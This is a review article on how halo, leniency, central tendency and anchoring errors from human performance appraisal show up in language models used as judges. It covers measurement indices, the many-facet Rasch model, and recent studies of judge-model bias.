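# Halo, Leniency and Central Tendency Errors in Language Models Used as Preference Raters

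## Rater errors and judge models: terms and measures

A rater error is a consistent pattern in ratings that comes from the rater and not from the thing rated. Psychologists have studied rater errors since the early twentieth century, mostly in job performance appraisal, where a supervisor scores an employee on several qualities, such as dependability or job knowledge. The best-known errors are halo (one impression influences every score), leniency (the rater scores too high), severity (the rater scores too low), central tendency (the rater avoids the ends of the scale) and anchoring (a number the rater has already seen or given pulls the next score toward it).

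The same errors are now a concern with language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A judge model is a language model that scores or compares texts, usually the outputs of other models. Developers turn many of these judgements into preference labels, which are records of which of two responses to the same prompt was judged better. They then train further models on these labels, so judging errors can enter the training data.

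In *Rating the Ratings*, a review of how psychologists measure rater errors, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) pointed out that people usually collect ratings because they have no more objective measure. Sales can be counted, but someone has to judge whether a person "works well with colleagues" or "explains the answer clearly". There is therefore normally no true score to check a rating against. Ratings can also depend heavily on who gives them. In *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, McNeal (2019) cites a meta-analysis of 79 studies by Hoyt and Kerns, who attributed an average of 37% of the variance in ratings to the rater or to the pairing of rater and person rated. The figure was close to 50% when the rater had to infer something about the person.

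### How the errors got their names

Edward Thorndike named the halo error in 1920, in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. He examined superiors' ratings of army officers for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. For three of the raters, physique correlated on average .31 with intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Thorndike thought these correlations were too high and too even to reflect the officers' actual qualities. He concluded that the raters had thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior and let that feeling influence every score. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, attributed the error to judges rating people they like high in all the favourable abilities.

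According to Saal and colleagues, the other names followed within about a decade. Kingsbury wrote in 1922 about high and low raters and about a fear of making distinctions, but did not try to quantify either. In 1929 Kneeland called raters "lenient" when their averages were well above the middle of the scale. In 1931 Ford added the term "severe" and a way to correct ratings for both tendencies.

By the 1970s the names of these errors were familiar, but researchers measured them inconsistently. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles published in three psychology journals between 1975 and 1977. They found that researchers broadly agreed on what halo meant (a failure to tell apart distinct aspects of a person's work) but used four different statistics to measure it. Researchers also disagreed about how strong a claim the term implies. Nisbett and Wilson had argued in 1977 that a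 general impression might merely fill gaps, as when a supervisor who has seldom watched an employee deal with customers guesses from everything else. They argued that it might also change the specific scores even when the supervisor has enough information to give each one independently. Only an experiment can establish this stronger claim.

The definitions of leniency were a bigger problem, because they rested on different assumptions. Some authors defined it as scores higher than the person's work deserves. Others defined it as scores above the midpoint of the scale, which assumes that the average employee belongs at the midpoint. McNeal calls this assumption unfounded in most cases, since employers spend a good deal of money to hire and keep people who are better than that. A few researchers looked at skewness, the lopsidedness of the score distribution, but a group of mostly strong employees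 will produce a skewed distribution even when the rater isn't lenient.

The alternative is to compare the rater with a reference. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) distinguishes two frames for this comparison. An internal frame compares the rater with other raters, and an external frame compares the rater with benchmark scores, usually ones agreed on by experts. A rater can look severe within a lenient group but lenient next to the experts, so a claim of leniency is hard to interpret without knowing which frame was used.

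Range restriction means using only a narrow part of the scale, and central tendency is the special case where that part lies around the midpoint. A supervisor who gives everyone a 6 or a 7 out of 7 restricts the range without showing central tendency, but the employer learns as little about who is better as it would from ratings clustered around the midpoint.

### Every index on one table

Suppose two judge models, A and B, score the same five responses from 1 to 7 for correctness, clarity and brevity, and a group of experts has agreed on reference scores. Each cell gives the three scores in that order. All the numbers are invented.

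| Response | Reference | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 5, 7 | 7, 6, 7 | 5, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 6, 7, 4 | 7, 7, 6 | 4, 5, 4 |
| 3 | 5, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 3, 3 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 6 | 6, 7, 7 | 4, 4, 4 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 4, 4 |

The usual indices come out as follows.

| Index | Error | Reference | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score minus the scale midpoint (4) | Leniency | +1.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
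| Mean score minus the reference mean (5) | Leniency | 0.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Standard deviation within a dimension | Range restriction | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Average distance of scores from the midpoint | Central tendency | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Average correlation between dimensions | Halo | .27 | .75 | .33 |
| Average standard deviation across dimensions, within a response | Halo | 1.20 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

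Judge B's mean rating equals the scale midpoint, so the midpoint index classes B as neither lenient nor severe. But the reference ratings average one point above the midpoint, so B is actually one point too severe. Judge A is lenient by both measures, though the midpoint index makes its leniency look twice as large as it is.

The standard deviation measures how far scores spread around their mean, and it is smaller for both judges than for the experts. A's scores cluster near the top of the scale, so they show range restriction without central tendency. B's cluster around the midpoint of 4, at an average distance of only 0.4 points. Some of the articles in the 1980 review measured central tendency by how close the mean lies to the midpoint. This can mislead, because a rater who gave only 1s and 7s could also have a mean of 4.

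The halo calculation starts with the correlation between a judge's scores on each pair of dimensions. Judge A's correctness scores differ from their mean of 6 by 1, 1, −1, 0 and −1, and the clarity scores by 0, 1, −1, 1 and −1. Multiplying these pair by pair and adding gives 3. The squares add up to 4 for each dimension, so the correlation is 3/4, or .75. A's other two pairs of dimensions have the same correlation. The experts' scores also correlate, at .27 on average. This is true halo, the correlation that really exists in the responses, and only the excess over it counts as the judge's error.

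By this index, A has a halo problem and B has hardly any. The last row shows how much a judge's three scores for one response differ. On that measure B (0.46) looks almost as bad as A (0.35), while the experts are at 1.20. B's scores for a response are close together because all of B's scores are close together, so central tendency can be mistaken for halo when this measure is used.

With real ratings, too, the result can depend on the choice of index. Saal and colleagues report their own study, in which police sergeants rated their subordinates on an ordinary graphic scale and on a mixed standard scale, where the rater compares the person with descriptions of behaviour in scrambled order. The graphic scale showed less halo when measured by correlations between dimensions, the mixed standard scale showed less when measured by the spread within each person's scores, and a principal components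 analysis found no difference. For leniency, the means favoured the mixed standard scale, but skewness favoured the graphic scale.

Part of their remedy was to have every rater score every person on every dimension, which they admitted is seldom feasible outside a laboratory. If each supervisor rates only one person, a high average may mean a lenient supervisor or an excellent employee, and no statistic can distinguish the two. Judge models are much easier to study than people in this respect, because they can score every item as often as needed for a small fee.

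Anchoring has no row in the table because finished scores alone don't clearly show it. To detect it, a researcher has to vary the earlier number, keep the response the same and check whether the score changes.

### How a judge model produces a rating

A judge model receives its task as text, called the prompt. The prompt normally contains an instruction, a rubric (a written description of what to score and what the scores mean), the text to judge and the required answer format. The model generates its answer as it would any other text, and an ordinary program then extracts the score.

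In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models from four companies mark 977 Brazilian practice essays for the ENEM, the national secondary-school exam. The prompt contained the official rubric, which scores five competencies from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. The models had to answer in compact JSON, a machine-readable format for labelled values, using at most 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to write out reasons before scoring. Sunkavalli set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to 0.7. The same prompt could therefore produce different scores, so every model marked every essay at least three times. When a model gave a score the scale did not allow, such as 100, which falls between 80 and 120, Sunkavalli moved it to the nearest allowed value.

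Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 fairly small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) score 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They turned off the models' randomness. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave nine models a ten-question survey about how hateful a social media comment was, using the same wording as for human annotators.

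A researcher can ask for scores on all the dimensions in one call, meaning one prompt and its answer, or make a separate call for each, and this choice bears directly on halo. In Sunkavalli's main set-up, all five scores came in a single answer, so by the time a model generated the fourth, the first three were already part of the text it was continuing. Separate calls remove those earlier scores, but the model still has the whole essay in its prompt and can still form something like a single impression of it. Sunkavalli also tried separate calls, with six of the cheaper models and 125 essays. Separating ratings is an old idea in performance appraisal. Stockford and Bissell reported in 1949 that how strongly traits correlated depended on how far apart they were on the form, and Texas Wesleyan University's *Performance Appraisal Part 2*, a textbook chapter, advises supervisors to rate attendance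 one day and dependability the next.

A judge model can also be shown two responses and asked which is better, overall or on a named dimension. Cong and colleagues list rankings and category labels as further options. A choice between two responses has no midpoint or spread, so most of the indices above cannot be computed from preference labels collected this way. A developer can also get a choice indirectly, by having the model score each response separately and picking the one with the higher score.

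### The many-facet Rasch model

Simple averages mix up the rater with whatever the rater happened to rate. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989 as an extension of Georg Rasch's earlier work on tests, separates the two. Myford and Wolfe (2003), in *Detecting and Measuring Rater Effects Using Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, showed researchers how to study leniency, central tendency and halo with it, and several recent papers on judge models use it. In the form that Cong and colleagues give, it reads:

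log( P(c+1) / P(c) ) = quality − rater severity − dimension difficulty − category threshold

P(c) is the probability that a rater gives a response the score c on some dimension, and P(c+1) is the probability of the next score up. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of, say, a 4 rather than a 3, and four factors affect those odds.

- Quality belongs to the response. It is a single number, the same for every rater and every dimension, and a higher value raises the odds of the higher score.
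- Rater severity belongs to the rater. A severe rater has lower odds of giving the higher score to any response whatever.
- Dimension difficulty belongs to the dimension. If high marks for brevity are hard to get from anyone, brevity has a high difficulty.
- The category threshold belongs to the step between two neighbouring scores. If raters part with a 5 reluctantly, the threshold between 4 and 5 is high.

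Quality, severity, difficulty and threshold are all in logits, so one can add and subtract them. Suppose a response has quality 1.0, the rater has severity 0.5, the dimension has difficulty 0.2, and the step from 3 to 4 has a threshold of 0.3. Subtracting the other three values from quality gives zero, so a 3 and a 4 are equally likely. With a more lenient rater, of severity −0.5, the result is 1.0, and the odds of a 4 over a 3 rise to about 2.7 to 1.

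Software estimates all these numbers together from the whole set of ratings, and it works even when many ratings are missing. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, fitted such a model to a German language exam in which 88% of the possible ratings were missing. They could do this because enough essays had gone to more than one rater to link all the ratings. The meaning of "severe" depends on which way the scale runs. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, a higher score means a more hateful comment, so a severe rater is reluctant to call a comment hateful.

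The basic model has no term for central tendency. Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, a guidance page for users of its Rasch software, suggests giving each rater a separate set of thresholds. Central tendency then shows up as very high probabilities for a rater's middle scores.

### Residual halo

The equation has no halo term either, but halo shows up in the residuals, which are the actual scores minus the scores the model expects. Once the software has estimated the four terms, it can calculate the expected score from a given rater for a given response and dimension by multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding the results. On a three-point scale with probabilities of .21, .58 and .21, the expected score is 2, so a rater who gives a 3 has a residual of +1. Dividing by the standard deviation of the possible scores, here about 0.65, gives a standardised residual of about 1.5.

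Sunkavalli measures residual halo by correlating each judge's standardised residuals for every pair of dimensions and averaging the correlations. Unlike the plain correlation in the invented table, this average isn't inflated when essays range from very good to very bad, because the model has already allowed for each essay's quality. If a judge's residuals for grammar and argument still rise and fall together from essay to essay, the judge is marking whole essays up or down in a way that neither their estimated quality nor the judge's general severity explains. Residual halo is close to one of the four halo statistics in the 1980 review, the interaction between rater and person rated.

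The measure can overstate halo because some of the leftover correlation may be real. Two dimensions can be linked in the essays themselves beyond what a single quality number captures. The measure can also miss what Eckes and Jin, following Marais and Andrich, call a common rater halo effect. If the same feature sways all the raters in the same way, their shared impression becomes part of the quality estimate and leaves no trace in the residuals. This seems a greater concern for judge models, which have learned from much the same text, than for a panel of people.

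Residual halo also depends heavily on which raters are included in the estimation. Sunkavalli computed it twice for the same trained human raters. It ranged from .00 to .26 with only humans in the data, and from .36 to .59 with judge models included. This is probably because two human raters on their own largely define "quality", so that term absorbs their impressions, whereas with a larger panel those impressions remain as residual halo. A residual halo of .3 in one paper therefore cannot be compared with a .3 in another unless both papers used the same kind of data and estimated the model in the same way.

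The standard checks of how well each rater fits the model don't help much either. Eckes and Jin explain that halo makes a rater's scores look too predictable when the dimensions are about equally difficult and too erratic when they are not. They tried a newer version of the model, by Jin and Chiu, which sorts raters into a normal group and a halo group whose members treat all dimensions as one. In one data set, it identified three of the 12 human raters as ones who may have shown halo, but it fitted the data no better than the ordinary model.

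### Three views

There are three competing views of what these measures reveal about judge models. The first is that judge models rate much as people do. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) supports this view, having found the familiar human patterns when models rated individuals one at a time without clear objective standards. The second is that similar scores can have different causes. A supervisor may inflate a rating to spare an employee's feelings, for example, but the same paper found that this concern affects models much less. The third is that the indices are the wrong measure, because a rater can be free of halo, leniency and central tendency and still get the scores wrong.

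## The case that judge models err as human raters do

The case for the first view starts with how developers train language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text, most of it written by people. Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on a smaller set of examples that often includes people's answers and preferences. People are reluctant to condemn each other in writing. Performance reviews, managers' messages and articles about business leaders seldom call anyone's work unsatisfactory. A model that has learned to write this way, the argument goes, will also rate leniently, so researchers can study it with the tools they built for human raters.

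### Cases rated one at a time

Rilke and Sliwka set out the fullest version of this case in February 2026. They used one judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and told it to answer only with a number. In their first test, it rated the 2024 performance of the chief executives of S&P 500 companies. Each prompt gave the executive's name, the company and a five-point scale of the kind many employers use, from 1 ("Unsatisfactory") through 3 ("Meets Expectations") to 5 ("Outstanding / Exceptional"). The prompts included no profits or share prices, so the model had to rely on what it had learned about the executive in training.

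The model gave about 60% of the executives a 3, very few a 2 and almost none a 1. The average rating was 3.41, so most of the remaining executives must have got a 4.

Appraisal records from real companies show much the same pattern. Rilke and Sliwka collected published rating distributions from firms with five-point scales, including a survey of 63 Fortune 100 companies and a multinational with more than 6,000 managers in Germany and the United States. Supervisors in these firms hardly ever use the two lowest ratings. The most common rating is the middle one or the one above it, and many more employees are rated above the middle than below it.

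The resemblance is close, but it doesn't show that the model made a mistake. As the paper concedes, nobody has an objective definition of an exceptional year for a chief executive. People who run S&P 500 companies have also been heavily selected, so McNeal's objection to the midpoint applies here too, and perhaps few of them deserve a 1. The model still avoided the lowest rating when the prompt reserved it for the worst fifth of the group, which is stronger evidence of error.

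A test on job applications came closer to having a known answer, because each application was written to a set quality level. GPT-5-mini wrote short applications for three entry-level jobs: junior business analyst, graduate engineer trainee and junior software developer. The level for each application was drawn at random from five, ranging from the bottom 20% of applications to the top 20%. In one bottom-level example, the applicant "used Excel a bit" in group projects, while a top-level applicant had built data pipelines and improved forecasts by up to 15%. A separate run of the model then rated each text without being given its level.

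The model rated weak applications too high, mostly giving a 2 or a 3 to those at level 1 and a 3 or a 4 to those at level 2. It placed the strong ones more accurately. In Rilke and Sliwka's regression, the expected rating is about 2.3 for a level 1 application, 3.0 for level 2, 3.7 for level 3 and 4.4 for level 4. Ratings missed the preset level by 0.75 points on average and were about 0.7 points too high on average, so nearly all the misses must have been upward. IZA's *AI as the evaluator* (2026), a summary from the research network that published the paper, calls this the human habit of being "too nice".

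This is the paper's best evidence of leniency, but the benchmark is less reliable than it looks. The preset level is only an instruction to GPT-5-mini, which wrote the applications and may not produce a truly bad one even when told to. The scale's labels don't match the levels either. A 2 means "Needs Improvement", which seems a fair rating for an application from the bottom fifth. A 4 ("Exceeds Expectations") for a level 2 application is harder to justify.

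In a third test the model had real performance data. Workers hired online had typed out text from hard-to-read images. For each worker, the prompt gave the number of images they got right on one random page of ten, and the average and spread for all workers (the average was 42.5%). Most of the leniency disappeared, but 56.5% of the ratings were still 3s. Rilke and Sliwka think the model had no guide to how good a result must be to earn a 4, and so fell back on the middle category as human raters often do. But some of this bunching is probably sensible, because many workers are close to average and one page is weak evidence that a particular worker is not.

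The model mostly bunched its ratings in the middle for chief executives and mostly inflated them for job applications. The paper treats this as another similarity to human raters, because some of the published distributions from firms show mainly central tendency and others mainly leniency. But that variation also makes the comparison easy to pass, since almost any distribution with few low scores will resemble one of them.

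Preference labels come from judging text written by models, and judge models show some sign of leniency in that task too. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five judge models scored AI-written assessments of how risky particular merchants were. Their scores averaged 0.46 points above those of 26 payments industry experts. Whether a score looks severe depends on the comparison, since one that was 0.31 points below the other models was still 0.20 points above the experts. Because the human raters in this study were less lenient than the models, it is better evidence that judge models are lenient than that they are lenient because people are.

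### Planting a halo

Rilke and Sliwka asked for a single score per case, so their ratings cannot show halo. Other researchers have looked for it by adding a detail that should not matter and checking whether the judgement changed. If the detail really is irrelevant, true halo can't explain a change, because the rest of the case stays the same.

In an early study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 tests for each bias. In the halo tests, the model rated one attribute of something on a seven-point scale in two prompts, the second of which added a good or bad remark about an unrelated attribute. The halo score is the difference between the two ratings divided by the larger one, and it is positive when the rating moves in the direction of the remark. For example, if a favourable remark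 raises the rating from 4 to 6, the score is 2/6, or .33.

The 20 models averaged .34, while answering at random gave −.02. The lowest score was .14, for the smallest version of Llama 3.2, which failed to choose an answer in a third of the tests. The highest was .53, for WizardLM-2 8x22B. Size didn't obviously help, since Llama 3.1 scored .39 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and .40 with 405 billion. The models showed halo even though they could reason in writing before choosing a rating.

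These results are two years old, and the test can't fully separate the two kinds of halo that Nisbett and Wilson distinguished. Another model, GPT-4o, filled in the details of each scenario. If a scenario includes little information about the attribute in question, a good remark about something else may be a reasonable basis for a guess, which would be gap-filling, the milder kind of halo.

A famous name can have a similar effect. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) described two clothing start-ups, one selling eco-friendly children's clothes and the other sustainable fashion for millennials. They asked for an investor's view of which was more likely to succeed, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then added that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi backed one of the start-ups. Kazemi, a co-author of the paper, served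 as the unknown name. Compared with Kazemi's backing, Thiel's raised the probability of choosing that start-up by 12.7 percentage points and Musk's by 13.2.

Camuffo and colleagues call this a halo effect, but it is a weak example. The question was about success, and a rich, well-connected backer probably does improve a start-up's chances. The result also comes from one pair of businesses and one unknown name, with 20 answers per version. In another of their tests, rearranging the clauses of the question moved the answers by 8 to 28 points, so small changes of wording can affect the answers as much as a celebrity backer does.

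In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, a small study, Liu (2026) compared five models from 2025 with human figures, using ten usable answers per model for each version of a case. In an invented employment discrimination case, the models awarded employees roughly 1.6 to 3 times as much when the company was prestigious, compared with 3 times for people. In a murder-style sentencing question, where models rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10, an expert witness's university moved the rating by 0.1 to 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 for people. A defendant's occupation had no consistent effect. The models' biases were thus often in the same direction as people's, but mostly weaker. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier studies with different cases.

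### The inherited prior

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model is lenient towards chief executives because it learned "linguistic priors that favor moderate or favorable assessments" from the text it was trained on. Performance evaluations, managers' communications and public discussion of leaders lean towards praise and avoid extreme criticism. A prior is an expectation that a rater holds before looking at the case, and it largely determines the rating when the prompt supplies no objective standard.

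The idea fits their results quite well. It would explain why the model hardly ever gave an executive a 1, and why leniency shrank once the prompt contained actual performance figures. But they did not test it by measuring how positive the training text was or by comparing models trained on kinder and harsher text. Malberg and colleagues similarly assume that biases in general probably enter through both human-written training data and fine-tuning on human instructions and feedback.

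The closest thing to a test is *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). The researchers took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, that had shown different biases after fine-tuning, and fine-tuned each on its own original examples and, separately, on the other's. They repeated every run three times, to allow for chance variation in training, and scored the results on 32 biases, 30 of them from the tests by Malberg and colleagues. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning examples, the opposite of what we would expect if biases came mainly from fine-tuning. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

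This places the main source of bias in the stage where a model is trained on most of its human text, as the inherited-prior explanation requires, but it is far from confirming that explanation. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in training text, so the text may not be the cause. The tests covered halo and anchoring, among other biases, but not leniency or central tendency.

Fine-tuning also had large effects. One test measured whether a model's existing beliefs sway its verdict on an argument's logic. Before fine-tuning, both models scored close to zero. Afterwards, T5 scored .50 and OLMo scored −.32, a bias in the opposite direction. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a tendency and fine-tuning changes how it shows. If so, a judge model's leniency could depend a good deal on what its developer did after pretraining, even if the tendency came from human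 writing.

The model may instead have learned how people use five-point appraisal scales, where a 3 is the normal grade and a 1 means serious trouble. It could pick up this convention from text without having any general lean towards praise. Either habit would come from people, but unfamiliar scale labels should weaken a learned convention, whereas a general lean towards praise should persist. Training otherwise identical models on different bodies of text would test the inherited prior more directly, but Itzhak and colleagues rejected this kind of experiment as too expensive to be realistic.

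### Borrowing the tools

Many researchers have applied the methods for human raters to judge models without first establishing what causes the models' errors. Sunkavalli's audit of essay marking treats each judge model as one more examiner. Camuffo and colleagues call a model that labels text a "synthetic coder" and want it to meet the same standards of reliability as a human coder, a person who sorts or scores texts for research. In their scheme, different models take the place of different coders, and researchers also vary the prompt and repeat each run. One model isn't enough because, in their data, models disagreed about which of the two clothing businesses to choose. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose A every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose B 85% of the time.

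Sachdeva and Boudol make the fullest argument for applying the Rasch tools to judge models, and their hate speech data offer some support for the idea that models resemble human raters. The ten survey questions were designed for people and came from an earlier project in which more than 11,000 of them had labelled about 50,000 comments. Using only the answers of nine models, Sachdeva and Boudol estimated how hateful each comment in a large sample was. The resulting ranking correlated at .92 with the ranking derived from human answers. However, the models set a much higher bar than people on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, so models and people can rank comments similarly while using the scale differently.

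The success of these tools is weak evidence that people and language models err for the same reasons. A many-facet Rasch model estimates a rater's severity from the scores alone, so it can't distinguish a supervisor who is lenient to avoid an awkward conversation from a language model that is lenient because it repeats the tone of its training text.

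## The case that the likeness hides different causes

If a supervisor and a judge model overrate the same weak performer for unrelated reasons, a remedy that addresses the supervisor's reason may have no effect on the model. No single author argues this second view in full. Its strongest version combines experiments on why people inflate ratings with studies of how language models turn a judgement into a number.

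### Why people inflate ratings

Supervisors who rate too generously often do it on purpose. A low rating can start an argument with an employee the supervisor has to keep working with. It can also deprive the employee of a bonus or promotion, which a sympathetic supervisor may want to prevent. Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, cite a meta-analysis by Jawahar and Williams, who found that ratings were more lenient when they were used to decide pay rises or promotions than when they were used only for research or feedback.

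Other errors are unintended. In an annual appraisal, a supervisor has to sum up months of work after seeing only part of it and remembering even less. A general impression tends to last longer than the memory of specific incidents, so a supervisor who can't recall the details may rely on that impression, which produces halo, or choose a safe middle score. A judge model doesn't have this problem in the same form, because the whole response is in its prompt while it generates the score.

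Kusterer and Sliwka put the deliberate part into a formula, building on earlier work by the economists Prendergast and Topel. In words, it reads:

rating = best estimate of performance + (concern for the worker × what the worker gains from a higher rating) / (weight on accuracy)

The best estimate is what a rational person would conclude from the evidence. The worker's gain includes any bonus and the pleasure of being rated well. The weight on accuracy reflects the supervisor's own wish to be right and any payment for being right. The formula predicts that ratings will rise when a bonus depends on them and fall again when supervisors are paid for accuracy.

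### The bonus experiment

To test these predictions, Kusterer and Sliwka ran the image-typing experiment that later supplied Rilke and Sliwka's worker data. It had 780 workers and a separate group of supervisors, who each rated one worker from 0 to 100. In the main versions, the supervisor saw the worker's result on only one of ten pages, along with the overall figures for all workers. The instructions said the rating should reflect the percentage of images the worker got right across all ten pages, so every rating had a correct answer.

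Some supervisors also learned that the worker would receive $1 plus a bonus of up to $2, depending on the rating. Ten extra points were worth 20 cents to the worker and cost the supervisor nothing, because the researchers paid the bonus. The two never met, so the supervisor had little reason to fear an argument. The page result stayed on the screen during the rating, so the supervisor had little need to rely on memory. But concern for the worker could still affect the rating.

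Both predictions held. Without a bonus, supervisors' ratings averaged 43.2, while true performance averaged 42.6. With a bonus, ratings averaged 51.5, while true performance averaged 42.8. When supervisors could also earn more by being accurate, the average rating fell to 46.7.

Rilke and Sliwka then gave GPT-5-mini the same information and instructions, with and without the sentences about the bonus. Human raters scored workers with the same page result 9.7 points higher when a bonus depended on the rating. The model's ratings changed by less than 0.1 points.

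The model was also more accurate than people. After allowing for how misleading the single page was, its ratings were about 9 points closer to true performance without a bonus and almost 13 points closer with one. Nearly all its ratings followed the formula 20.2 plus 0.525 times the percentage correct on the page, so a worker who got 30% of the page right received about 36 and one who got 80% right received about 62. These ratings are close to the best possible estimates from a single page, even though their pull toward the average looks like central tendency.

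People's average ratings followed a similar line when there was no bonus, but individual supervisors gave very different ratings to workers with the same page result. The page result and the bonus together explained 27% of the variation in human ratings and 99% of the variation in the model's.

These results support the second view because people and GPT-5-mini were lenient under different conditions. People were accurate on average until someone's pay was at stake. GPT-5-mini was lenient towards job applications when the prompt mentioned no consequences, and it wasn't lenient here even when a bonus was involved. Something other than concern about a worker's pay probably inflated its ratings of the applications.

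The test is limited, though, because rating a typist from a page result is close to arithmetic and leaves little room for generosity. Rilke and Sliwka didn't add a bonus to the job applications, where the evidence was vaguer and a model might have responded to it. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Over Content* that three open-weight judge models called responses unsafe about 3 percentage points less often, on average, when told that their scores would affect what happened to the rated model. The bonus moved people in the same direction, which suggests that stakes can affect judge models too.

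### Preferred numbers

A model's leniency might come from the way it generates numbers rather than from concern for the person rated. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. When the prompt asks for a score, the probability of each digit depends on the text being judged, but it can also depend on how likely the model is to produce that digit in general. A model that favours 4s will then look lenient on a five-point scale, even if it has no tendency to judge texts favourably.

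Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) reported an early sign of this in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long superseded, score news summaries from 1 to 100. Most of the 64,000 scores fell between 70 and 100, and very few fell below 60. The models gave 90 and 95 far more often than neighbouring values such as 92, with smaller peaks at other multiples of five.

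An index of leniency or range restriction would flag these scores, but kindness doesn't easily explain the peaks at 90 and 95. The peaks also aren't clear evidence that the models' errors have different causes from people's. Stureborg and colleagues point out that people prefer round numbers too, and that academic grading also rarely uses scores from 1 to 60. The models may have learned both habits from human text, but the paper doesn't establish whether they did.

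Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured language models' preferences for particular numbers without giving the models anything to judge. They asked five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for a random number within the range of the rating scale. A model with no preference would give each number the same probability. Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest numbers, Gemma favoured both ends of the range, and Qwen and Mistral tended to produce a 1. These preferences shifted considerably when the researchers put the instructions for a rating task before the request.

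They then corrected the models' scores for these preferences. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4, so each number should have a probability of .20, but the model picks 4 with a probability of .40. At full strength, the correction halves the weight of 4 when the model scores a real text. The researchers tuned the strength on examples with human scores.

The version of the correction that included the task instructions raised the average rank correlation with human scores from .34 to .38 for summary coherence and from .62 to .72 for sentence similarity. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama, whose correlation rose from .07 to .47. The other four models were already doing fairly well and improved only a little.

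The correction hardly improved ratings of the helpfulness of chatbot responses, the task closest to preference labelling. The average correlation rose only from .13 to .14. Four of the five models gave most responses a 3 out of 4, although 4 was the most common human score. The same models seldom chose 3 as a random number, so a preference for that digit can't explain why they gave it so often. The correction therefore gave 3 more weight, not less. Asato and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited ability of these small models. Number preference causes some distorted scores, but evidently not all.

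*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that scores changed when the researchers reordered the rubric or replaced the usual numbers with letters or Roman numerals. Performance improved when the rubric listed the highest score first or used these less familiar labels.

### Scores that depend on earlier text

A model's earlier output becomes input for the rest of its answer, so a harsh critique written before the score affects the score. If the model gives the score first, as Stureborg and colleagues asked it to, the explanation can't have influenced the score and may only justify it.

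When a model scores several dimensions in one answer, its earlier scores can influence the later ones. A supervisor who fills in a form from top to bottom has a similar problem, but can go back and change the first score after thinking about the third. A judge model that must answer only with numbers can't, so its scores may match closely even if it has nothing like a general impression of the response. In that case, scoring each dimension in a separate call should help a lot.

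### From judgement to output

The most direct evidence that models have causes of their own comes from work on their internal computations. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked why a model's verdict can depend on the form of answer requested. In one example, Gemma-3-12B read two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. (The example is weaker than it looks, because someone who finds two sentences moderately similar could reasonably give both answers.)

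The researchers studied five open models on five tasks, including judging grammar and rating the sentiment of reviews and the quality of chatbot responses. For each task, they built pairs of prompts that were alike except that one deserved a higher rating. They then traced which internal connections carried the difference to the answer, first for 1-to-5 ratings and then for category answers such as yes or no.

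Both kinds of answer shared part of the path, which Feldhus and colleagues call the "latent evaluator", in the middle and later layers of the model. Near the end, the path splits into separate branches that turn the judgement into a digit or a word. When the researchers switched off the shared part, the models' ratings collapsed. In four of the five models, this generally harmed performance on tests of factual knowledge less than switching off the same number of random components did. This suggests that the shared part is fairly specific to judging.

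The researchers also copied the shared part's activity from a prompt that called for the top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally produce a "No". If the shared part carries the judgement, the answer should change to "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed in at least 99% of cases on most tasks. The rate was much lower for most other combinations of model and task. On chatbot responses, for example, it was 41% for Qwen2.5-14B and 5% for Gemma-3-27B.

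Feldhus and colleagues think the final stage did not use the copied signal in these cases, but acknowledge that the supposedly shared activity may be partly specific to the answer format. Their account is therefore well supported for one small model and only plausible for the others. They also didn't measure leniency or central tendency. If the account is right, a model could distinguish good responses from bad ones internally, then lose some of that distinction when it converts the judgement into a score. The closest human equivalent is a supervisor who has a clear opinion but is unsure whether it amounts to a 3 or a 4.

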